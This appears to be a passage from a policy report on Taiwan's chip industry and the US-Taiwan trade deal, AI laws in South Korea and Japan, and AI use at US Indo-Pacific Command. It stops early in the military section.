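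TSMC also dominates the next step, advanced packaging. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it. In its CoWoS method, TSMC mounts the processor and several memory stacks on a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring, then fixes the slice to a base that connects to the circuit board. Data moves between the processor and memory far faster than across an ordinary board. TechSpot describes packaging capacity as one of the biggest constraints on the supply of AI chips. TSMC is adding two more packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, according to Investing News Network's *TSMC Boosts US Presence with US$100B Arizona Investment* (2026).

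Customers cannot easily switch foundries, because engineers design a chip for one company's process and would have to redo much of the work for another's. If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI labs could keep using the chips they already had, but Nvidia and its competitors would have very few new ones to sell for years.

### The agreement of January and February 2026

Washington responded to this dependence with a trade deal that rewards Taiwanese companies for building in the United States. The two sides signed it in two parts, through their representative offices. The first is a memorandum of understanding on investment, dated 15 January 2026, twelve days before Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica. The second is an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, dated 12 February.

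The memorandum contains the chip terms. Its text was not public when the two sides signed it, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted, so the main official account is a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion in new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest there. Adding the two to get $500 billion, as some accounts do, is misleading because the government pays on a guarantee only if a borrower fails to repay.

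The fact sheet also lists a 15% cap on the general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods, which had been 20%. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the 15% includes the ordinary customs duty, and goods with an ordinary duty above 15% are charged only that duty.

The general tariff soon lost its legal basis when the Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, which President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration has been rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. Since July, some Taiwanese goods have faced a 10% tariff after an investigation into forced labour. On 25 November, American officials proposed a 15% tariff for Taiwan after a second investigation, into excess industrial capacity. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in ABC Color's *Taiwán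 confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026) that the final rate will not be known until early 2027.

Chips and AI servers are exempt from the November proposal. They come under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. The court ruling did not affect Section 232. A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips has applied since 15 January, but it exempts chips imported for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that importers paid the tariff on hardly any of the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

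Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a much broader chip tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. He has warned Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that they could face rates of up to 100% if they do not invest there, according to The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). A review that could have ended the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). On 26 November, Cheng said Washington had still not announced the broader tariff.

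| Term | What the official texts provide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | At least $250 billion from Taiwanese companies | Companies have announced or signalled about $255 billion by Taipei's count |
| Credit guarantees | At least $250 billion from Taiwan | Agreed in the memorandum, which the legislature has yet to review |
| General tariff | 15%, including ordinary duty | Original tariff struck down; 15% proposed under Section 301 |
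| Car parts and timber | At most 15% under Section 232 | In force since 1 May |
| Chips | Tariff-free quota tied to new U.S. capacity | No effect until Washington announces the broader tariff |

The February trade agreement is not in force. A U.S. notice in May applied the memorandum's terms on car parts, timber and aircraft components but stated that the trade agreement "has not yet entered into force", according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. In October, Premier Cho Jung-tai said he would send the memorandum and the agreement to Taiwan's legislature once the U.S. investigations were over and the agreed terms were safe, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART：待301調查底定再送立院*.

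The agreement will give Taiwan little protection from new tariffs, even after it takes effect. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lets each side impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security. The law firm note by International Trade Insights (2026) adds that the agreement does not refer to Section 232 tariffs, so the chip preference depends on the memorandum.

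Taiwan's obligations in the February text are more specific. Taiwan must align its export controls with American ones and take further steps to stop advanced chips from reaching China. It also promises not to enter science partnerships with governments of "countries of concern", especially on AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin has already announced plans to criminalise unauthorised shipments of AI servers and advanced chips to China, which Taiwan had not previously treated as a crime.

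### How the chip quota works

The quota lets a Taiwanese company import chips tariff-free in proportion to the factories it builds in the United States. While a factory is under construction, the company can import 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the factory is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. In both periods, the duty it owes is:

duty = *t* × *v* × max(0, *M* − *kP*)

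Here *t* is the tariff rate above the quota, *v* is the value of a wafer's worth of chips, *M* is the number of wafers' worth of chips imported, *P* is the new American capacity, and *k* is 2.5 or 1.5. The fact sheet specifies only a "lower preferential" rate above the quota. Cheng said that rate will be at most 15%, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

Suppose a company is building a factory in Arizona to process 240,000 wafers a year, and American customers buy 700,000 wafers' worth of its chips a year, at $20,000 per wafer. During construction, all the chips come from Taiwan. The quota exempts 600,000 wafers' worth from duty, so the company pays duty on the other 100,000. At 15%, the duty is $300 million. Without a quota, it would be $2.1 billion at the same rate, or $14 billion if Lutnick imposed 100%.

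When the factory opens, it supplies 240,000 wafers a year, and imports fall to 460,000. The quota falls by the same amount, to 360,000, so 100,000 wafers are still subject to duty and the tariff bill does not change. In both periods, the company can supply American customers with 2.5 times its American capacity tariff-free. If it uses the whole allowance after completion, 40% of that supply will come from its American factory.

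The terms therefore reward a company for building a factory and don't penalise it once the factory is finished, but the company has to start another one to supply more of the American market tariff-free. In the Korea Times opinion piece, a trade lawyer argues that this gives TSMC an advantage with customers over competitors without similar American production. South Korea has only a promise of terms at least as favourable as those in future agreements covering a comparable volume of chip trade.

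The fact sheet does not specify whether officials will count wafers, chips or dollars, or how they will treat chips inside finished products. The treatment of those chips could matter more than the multiples, because TSMC ships most of its chips to assemblers, and many enter the United States inside servers or phones. The importer that owes the duty may therefore not be TSMC. Cheng says Taiwanese suppliers can share in the exemptions even if they do not build in America themselves.

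### Arizona and the rule on the newest chips

TSMC has committed $265 billion to its campus in Phoenix, Arizona, including $100 billion it added in July 2026. At a groundbreaking there on 4 December, Trump put the total at $365 billion, but a company spokesperson said the commitment had not increased, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. Trump also credited the project to his tariffs. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and the Biden administration supported it with up to $6.6 billion in grants, so tariffs can explain the later expansion at most.

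TSMC's plan for Arizona is ten chip factories and two packaging plants. Only the first factory is producing chips, using a 4-nanometre process. The second should start volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC will begin installing equipment in the third in September 2027 and is preparing the site of the fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC has not given a timetable for the factories it added to the plan in July and says the pace will depend on demand.

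In April 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said Arizona would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. He was describing a plan for six factories, so the share could now be higher, depending on how fast TSMC expands in Taiwan. Either way, most of that capacity would stay in Taiwan into the 2030s.

Taiwan's government also wants to keep the newest technology in Taiwan. Officials said in late 2025 that they would require a Taiwanese chipmaker's factories abroad to be at least two generations behind its most advanced process at home, a rule known as N-2. They had previously required a gap of one generation.

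The first Arizona factory meets this standard because its 4-nanometre process is two generations behind TSMC's 2-nanometre chips, which first brought in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (2026). The second factory is due to make 3-nanometre chips, which are only one generation behind. It will comply only if Taiwan is producing a newer generation than 2-nanometre chips when it opens. TSMC planned to introduce an improved process called A16 in late 2026, but officials will have to decide whether it counts as a full generation.

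Under Taiwan's N-2 rule, TSMC could not start 2-nanometre production at its Arizona factories until its technology in Taiwan was two generations ahead. The rule delays the transfer of each process but does not limit how many factories TSMC can build. If Washington demanded a new process sooner, Taipei would have to choose between enforcing the rule and keeping its tariff terms.

### Electricity and the nuclear referendum

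TSMC's expansion in Taiwan depends on electricity generated mostly from imported fuel. Fossil fuels produced 82.1% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 and renewables 11.9%, according to Swissinfo's *Taiwan*, and nearly all of the fuel arrives by sea. Taiwan normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. In May 2025, it shut down its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant, under the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's "nuclear-free homeland" policy.

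On 28 November 2026, voters chose to abandon that policy. Eurasia Review's *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports preliminary results of 7,434,677 votes in favour and 4,557,768 against. The votes in favour were well above the required minimum of one quarter of the electorate. A similar referendum in August 2025 had failed because too few people voted. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party proposed the 2026 referendum, arguing that chipmakers and AI companies need a stable power supply.

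The vote does not restart any reactor. The cabinet says it will accept nuclear power only if it is safe, there is a solution for the waste and society broadly agrees. Taiwan's nuclear regulator had already approved a plan in September to restart Maanshan, subject to further safety checks, according to ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición sobre regreso de energía* (2026). The Associated Press report in Business Standard's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026) puts a possible restart two years away.

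Maanshan would do little to meet growing demand, since nuclear power supplied just under 5% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. It would be more useful in a blockade, because a reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel, whereas a gas plant needs regular deliveries. Opposition parties made this argument during the 2025 campaign, and taz's *Volksabstimmung in Taiwan* observed that it was awkward for a governing party that stresses the threat from China.

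Under the trade agreement, Taiwan plans to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied natural gas and crude oil from 2025 through 2029. American gas makes Taiwan less dependent on other suppliers, but tankers from Texas would have to pass the same blockade as tankers from Qatar. The agreement's requirement to build more gas storage does more for Taiwan's security than the purchases do.

### The silicon shield

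Many Taiwanese see the chip industry as protection against China. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the term in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. According to this argument, China would not attack Taiwan, since Chinese factories need its chips, and the United States would come to Taiwan's aid because it needs them too.

It is hard to show that chips have ever deterred China. Beijing has not invaded Taiwan since 1949, and for most of that time the island's chip industry was unimportant or did not exist. The difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of fighting the United States are enough to explain the peace. China's leaders also treat Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, for which they may accept a large economic loss.

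American policy has also made China's dependence on Taiwanese chips less of a deterrent. Since 2022, export controls have stopped TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose fewer of those chips in a war than it once would have. It would still lose the Taiwanese chips that go into its phones, cars and factory equipment. That loss would hurt China and probably gives Beijing one more reason to wait, but it is weak evidence that chips alone would prevent an attack.

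The argument looks stronger on the American side, because the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI processors if Taiwan's factories stopped. But no treaty obliges Washington to defend Taiwan, and so far it has responded to its dependence mainly by moving production. Supporters of the shield expect that dependence to guarantee American help, but Lutnick sees it as a weakness to remove before a crisis. In September 2025, he proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, arguing that it could not protect the island if it relied on Taiwan for nearly all of them.

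If TSMC's Arizona factories succeed, a future president will have less reason to intervene, though the effect should be gradual. One working factory making older chips does not end U.S. dependence on Taiwan, and the Arizona campus will rely on TSMC's research in Taiwan even after more of its factories open. The shield would be much weaker if TSMC also moved its research and newest processes, which the N-2 rule is meant to prevent.

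Dependence can also make a crisis more dangerous. China could threaten the American AI industry without invading Taiwan, by stopping ships around the island. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested deterring an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories so that China could not have them.

China probably could not run Taiwan's chip factories if it seized them. They need foreign machines, software, chemicals and constant technical support, and TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. This removes one motive for an attack, but Chinese leaders might still want to halt Taiwan's production if they came to believe that American compute would decide the AI competition. A government would find this more tempting the more strongly it believed in the frontier theory of that competition.

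The shield is therefore best understood as a loss that both powers would suffer in a war. It gives them reasons for caution, but neither can use it to predict what the other will do.

### The cost of a war or blockade

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that cost in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. It modelled a Chinese invasion that draws in the United States, and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off from world trade without a war. The estimates combine the effects of losing Taiwanese chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and a shock to financial markets.

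| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

The war would cost the world about $10 trillion. For most countries, the largest loss would come from the chip shortage, because a car or laptop factory stops when it lacks even one chip. China would do worse than the United States in both cases, since it would also lose trade with the Americans and their allies.

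These figures depend on untestable assumptions. The economists based Taiwan's 40% loss on other recent wars and assumed that the fighting would stay local. The estimate also predates most of the AI boom. High-performance computing, which includes AI, now brings in 66% of TSMC's revenue, so a halt today would hit data centres and the stock market harder than the 2024 model estimated. American production has also grown since then, but it comes from one factory.

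### How Taipei judges the bargain

President Lai Ching-te called the February agreement a "pivotal moment" for Taiwan's economy, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan Leader Calls US Trade Pact 'Pivotal'* (2026). His government defends the deal largely by comparing Taiwan with its competitors. The deal gave Taiwan the same 15% tariff as Japan and South Korea, and it promised better terms than most for chips and other technology products, which make up over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Cheng argues that Taiwan secured these terms before Washington set the chip tariff, and that Taiwanese companies will pay the eventual rate if it is below 15%.

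The investment pledge was also a smaller concession than it sounded. It included $100 billion that TSMC had committed before the deal. In October, Kung counted about $200 billion of TSMC investment since Trump returned to office, plus $55 billion that AI server and chip supply companies said they were willing to invest. By that count, Taiwan has already reached $250 billion, though the $55 billion is only an expression of interest. Cho described the investments as the companies' own decisions, which the government only supports.

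Taiwan's government will let only part of the industry leave. Cheng rejected Lutnick's idea of an even split in October 2025. When he spoke in January of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, she said this was impossible. The quota's 40% is a much smaller demand because it applies only to the chips a company sells tariff-free to American customers.

Opposition lawmakers warned in January that the deal could hollow out Taiwan's chip industry. Their concern is reasonable for suppliers and engineers, who may follow TSMC to Arizona, but less so for TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which are running at full capacity and still expanding. The KMT and the Taiwan People's Party together hold a narrow majority in the legislature, so President Lai cannot get the agreement approved without some of their votes.

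If lawmakers reject the agreement, they could jeopardise tariff terms that Taiwan's largest company needs, and Washington could blame Taipei for the failure. If they approve it, they will accept binding duties on export controls and dealings with China in return for a chip preference that Washington has not yet had to honour. Because Cho decided to wait for the American tariffs, lawmakers should at least know more about what Taiwan is getting before they vote, probably in 2027.

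## AI law in South Korea and Japan and their technology agreements with the United States

South Korea and Japan, like Taiwan, negotiated a 15% American tariff. In 2025, both were also settling the details of their first AI laws. South Korea's law imposes duties on AI companies, but the government has put off most penalties until at least January 2027. Japan's law has no penalties, but the government began drafting some after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026 how well AI could find software flaws. In both countries, the rules for frontier AI would mostly affect American companies.

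### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The country was the first to enforce a comprehensive national AI law, as Cho explains in *Could you be fined for AI content?* (2026), because the European Union is phasing in its own act through 2027. Much of the Korean act promotes the industry by supporting research, start-ups and data centres. Its text gives little detail on which companies each duty applies to, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so the practical rules come from a presidential decree and the science ministry's guidelines.

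The duties apply to companies that develop or provide AI, not to the people who use it. They cover high-impact systems, high-performance systems and generative AI, and a product can belong to more than one category.

Whether a system counts as high-impact depends on its use. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) gives hiring, loan reviews and medical advice as examples. The provider must tell users that the service relies on AI, draw up a plan to protect them, make sure a person can supervise the system and step in, and keep records of its safety work. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the provider must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before putting it into a product.

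The ministry interprets "high-impact AI" narrowly. Two days before the law took effect, it told reporters that the term meant fully automated systems in critical sectors and that no Korean service yet qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Fully autonomous cars may be the first to qualify. These duties would probably not apply to a bank whose staff make the final decision on each loan, even if AI ranked the applicants.

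High-performance AI is the Korean term for frontier models, and the main test is how much computation went into training. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate training computation as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. On 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, training would take about two months.

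A developer above the threshold may have to carry out a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the ministry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, and California's current law uses it too. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high.

In January, the ministry believed that no model in the world met the Korean test. It must have relied on more than computation, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold. The decree's other criteria are whether a model uses the most advanced technology and whether it could cause wide and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. Several models released in 2026 have almost certainly passed 10²⁶, so the ministry will have to decide whether a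 model that can break into computer networks is dangerous enough to meet the test.

Providers of generative AI must clearly label deepfakes and anything else that people could mistake for real, but they may mark other output invisibly in its metadata.

Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea to deal with the regulator. The requirement covers companies with global revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in the country. As of January, it applied to OpenAI and Google. Other foreign companies may need one if the ministry has fined them for ignoring an order, according to the International Trade Administration.

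### Enforcement and amendments since January 2026

The ministry usually responds to a violation by ordering the company to correct it, and imposes a fine only if the company ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003% of the global revenue that triggers the representative duty. For companies that large, an order to suspend a service is a greater threat than the fine.

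For at least the first year, the ministry is deferring fines and investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. It may extend this grace period, depending on market conditions and international standards. The law's duties already apply. In December 2025, the ministry refused to suspend them and kept the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). A company that breaks the law in 2026 will therefore probably get advice from the ministry's help desk rather than a penalty.

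Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 mainly promote AI. Public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when making purchases, and the government will support people who have difficulty using AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that lawmakers were working on more measures to help the industry, while companies were still unhappy with the criteria for high-impact AI.

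American critics object to the design of the law. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls its labelling rules and compute thresholds blunt and argues that regulators should instead judge how systems perform. The criticism of compute thresholds is partly right, since better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. But developers can calculate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet measure a model's hacking skill. A sensible law would probably use both compute thresholds and performance tests.

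### Japan's law and the effect of Mythos

Japan's AI Promotion Act is mostly about how the government organises itself. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It creates an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, and requires a national AI plan. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of the act's 28 articles effectively addresses companies, directing them to cooperate with government policy, and none carries a penalty. Another article lets the government gather information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Two sets of non-binding guidelines provide more detail.

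Japan's government adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025 and was already revising it six months later. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) links the revision to models such as Mythos. The cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July. It calls for a much stronger AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models, and for closer work with foreign agencies and developers. It also warns against relying too heavily on particular countries or companies, according to *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. Japan had gained access to Mythos in June and lost access to its successor within days.

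In the autumn, a wave of cyberattacks exposed the data of millions of people in Japan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government announced emergency measures on 6 November, including expert teams and the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, according to Infobae's *La primera ministra de Japón ordena revisar la ley de ciberseguridad* (2026). *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts the cost at $63 million.

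Since 1 October, a Japanese law on "active cyber defence" has let the authorities monitor communications and enter servers remotely to stop attacks before they do damage. Parliament passed it in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, so not all of Japan's new cyber powers are a response to frontier AI. Officials have since changed how they expect to use the law. National Cyber Director Yoichi Iida said in August that it was "inevitable" that Japan would use advanced AI for defence, with people still involved in the final decisions, according to Latif (2026), in *Japan mulls over utilizing cutting-edge AI systems to counter cyberattacks*.

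### The penalties Japan is drafting

A Japanese government working group began to rewrite the AI Promotion Act on 28 October 2026. At its second meeting, it considered a plan to add binding rules only for AI that meets two tests, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The model would have to be above a certain level of performance and pose a specific severe risk, such as helping with a cyberattack. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other AI.

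The group's outline of 18 November justifies the change on the grounds that some AI companies refused to cooperate when the government investigated them under the existing law. The outline does not name the companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

A fuller draft followed on 27 November. Providers of high-performance services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to report serious harm, or a concrete risk of it, to the government. The government would first recommend that a company correct inadequate safeguards, then order it to do so if it ignored the recommendation without good reason. The government could penalise a company only for defying an order or a demand for information, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas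 de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines deferred | Public consultation, then a bill in the 2027 session of parliament |
| Frontier models covered | At least 10²⁶ training operations, plus other criteria | High performance and enough users in Japan; no figures yet |
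| Main safety duties | Manage risks, protect users, report to the ministry | Block dangerous help, report serious harm |
| Foreign companies | Covered; the largest need a local representative | Covered if people in Japan use the service enough |
| Penalty | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Not set; the newspaper Nikkei reported up to 100 million yen (about $627,000) |

If Nikkei's figure is right, Japan's maximum fine would be about 30 times South Korea's. That would still be small for OpenAI or Anthropic, which *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests are the intended targets. The duty to answer the government's questions probably matters more, because officials cannot judge a model's safeguards without information from its developer. The draft leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises.

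AI companies gave the working group conflicting advice. Anthropic said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the group not to impose duties before a product's release. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, wanted foreign services to follow the same rules, arguing that the burden would otherwise fall on Japanese companies. The outline covers foreign services.

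The draft is harder to apply to open-weight models because it puts duties on whoever provides an AI service. A Japanese company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers may have no outside provider for the government to regulate. Members of the working group also raised the problem of models whose developers nobody can identify. If the final bill does not address these problems, it will regulate closed American models more strictly than Chinese models that people run privately.

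In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on developers' goodwill, which Japan found in 2026 was not always enough.

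### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan on 28 October 2025 and one with South Korea the next day, during President Trump's trip to Asia. Kratsios signed both for the White House. The deals are not legally binding and closely resemble one the United States had signed with Britain a month earlier (McKenzie, 2025).

The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says the governments want to "align regulatory and standards approaches". The phrase could mean that they should share a test method, or that Japan and South Korea should regulate as lightly as the United States. It does not require Japan or South Korea to repeal any law.

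The three governments plan to promote exports of American, Japanese and Korean components of the AI stack, which BowerGroupAsia's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* describes as the Trump administration's core objective. The plan suits all three because American AI servers already contain Korean memory and depend on Japanese tools and materials. Six months later, however, the rules for the American AI Exports Program let Japanese and Korean companies join a group but not lead one.

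The deals differ in some areas. Japan's includes fusion energy and mobile networks that can run AI on their own equipment, while South Korea's refers to advanced manufacturing. Earlier in 2025, the U.S. Energy Department had put South Korea on a list of "sensitive" countries, which worried Korean scientists who work with American laboratories. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the South Korean deal's promise of more research exchanges had eased much of that concern.

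Both deals also provide for the countries' AI safety institutes to work with CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models. According to MeriTalk, the work with South Korea aims to align global standards. The institutes already belonged to the same international network, which the Biden administration launched in San Francisco in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

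Shared test methods would reduce duplicate work for developers, who now have to satisfy each government separately. Anthropic asked the Japanese working group for a system in which one evaluation and one report would count in several countries. Common methods would also help a small institute check a company's results. But the deals do not give the Japanese or Korean institute a right to examine an American model before release, and Britain's institute nearly lost that access in 2026 despite a similar deal.

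### Whether Washington changed any rule

The most specific American demands on digital law appear in the trade fact sheet that Washington and Seoul published on 14 November 2025. The two governments committed to ensuring that Korean laws on digital services, including rules on online platforms and network usage fees, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Internet providers want to charge network usage fees to companies such as Netflix. The governments also agreed to make it easier to move data across borders. The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act.

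The timing suggests that these talks did not soften the Act. The science ministry announced the grace period on 17 September 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported, six weeks before the technology deal and two months before the fact sheet. It presented the grace period as help for companies, along with consulting and financial support. In December, after both agreements, the ministry left the decree largely unchanged and kept the local-representative duty, which applies only to foreign companies and in practice mostly to American ones. American negotiators had more reason to oppose that rule than any other in the Act, so the ministry's decision to keep it is the best evidence that they did not rewrite the law.

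U.S. pressure may still have had an undocumented effect. In August 2025, three weeks before the ministry announced the grace period, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The Korean government also said it would adapt its rules to trends in the United States, the EU and Japan, according to a law firm article on Mondaq. But it had good domestic reasons to be lenient, since the law also applies to South Korea's own young AI industry.

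Japan already preferred guidance before Trump's second term. In December 2024, a government panel recommended that the law regulate only where the state could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). Parliament followed that advice in May 2025.

Japan's recent change is even harder to attribute to Washington. The government moved towards penalties after signing the technology deal and after the June 2026 statement in favour of a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화* identifies Mythos as the direct trigger for the July policy change, and the cyberattacks and uncooperative companies added to the case for a law.

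American states have had a more visible influence. The Japanese draft leaves open the deadline for reporting an incident, but it cites California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027. The working group also studied California's compute threshold. It looked at laws that global companies already had to follow because it wanted to spare them a different set of rules in each country. The states provided a model for Tokyo even though the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

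The U.S. government still has time to object because Japan's government has not held the public consultation or introduced the bill, and the South Korean ministry has not decided when to start collecting fines.

### South Korea's national models and American chips

Seoul has also tried to reduce its dependence on foreign models. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage led the teams. The government provides chips, data and help with hiring, and wants the models to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. It planned to test the teams about every six months and eliminate the weakest.

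LG, SK Telecom and Upstage passed the first test in January 2026, while NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud failed because its model's image-processing component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that the model was not independent enough. The ministry later gave a place to Motif Technologies, a start-up.

South Korea eliminated Naver, one of its largest technology companies, over a single component. That standard for sovereign AI is much stricter than Singapore's, which allows a SEA-LION model built on Qwen. The Korean approach develops more skill at home because the teams must train a model from scratch. It also costs more and will probably produce a weaker model for the same money, since the teams cannot build on free Chinese work.

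The January models were far smaller than frontier models. SK Telecom's has 519 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. It uses about 33 billion of them per token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the AI Basic Act's threshold for high-performance AI. American developers will therefore reach that threshold long before Korean ones do, and could complain that the rule discriminates against them despite its neutral wording.

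This effort relies on American hardware. On 31 October 2025, two days after the technology deal, Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 AI processors over several years. Naver Cloud would get 60,000, while the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000. Most of the chips are for private companies, which want them for chip factories, cars and robots as well as language models.

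This combination would keep South Korea's national models running through another American cut-off like the one in June, but Washington could still refuse to license the next shipment of processors.

South Korea is less exposed than most of Nvidia's customers because Nvidia depends on Korean memory. Seoul would find it hard to use that leverage, since SK Hynix and Samsung would lose some of their most valuable sales if memory were withheld.

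## Military AI at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command and in AUKUS

U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would run a war with China, is one of the Pentagon's heaviest users of AI. From Hawaii, it directs American forces across the region, including those in Japan and South Korea. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Pentagon restored the command's older name, U.S. Pacific Command, in June 2026, but that the longer name remains in law unless Congress acts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in *Deterrence by Design* (2025), a Reagan Foundation panel discussion, that the command had adopted AI faster than any other part of the Pentagon.

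### AI tools at the headquarters

Indo-Pacific Command has had AI tools throughout its Hawaii headquarters since at least early 2025. The staff's hardest problem is tracking many decisions that affect each other. Before a ship can move into position to fire a missile, someone has to check its fuel, its route to a tanker, its launcher, its weapons and where it will reload. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, wants AI agents to follow all of these at once, which he described in March 2026 as something his staff were trying to do (Defense One, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, 2026).

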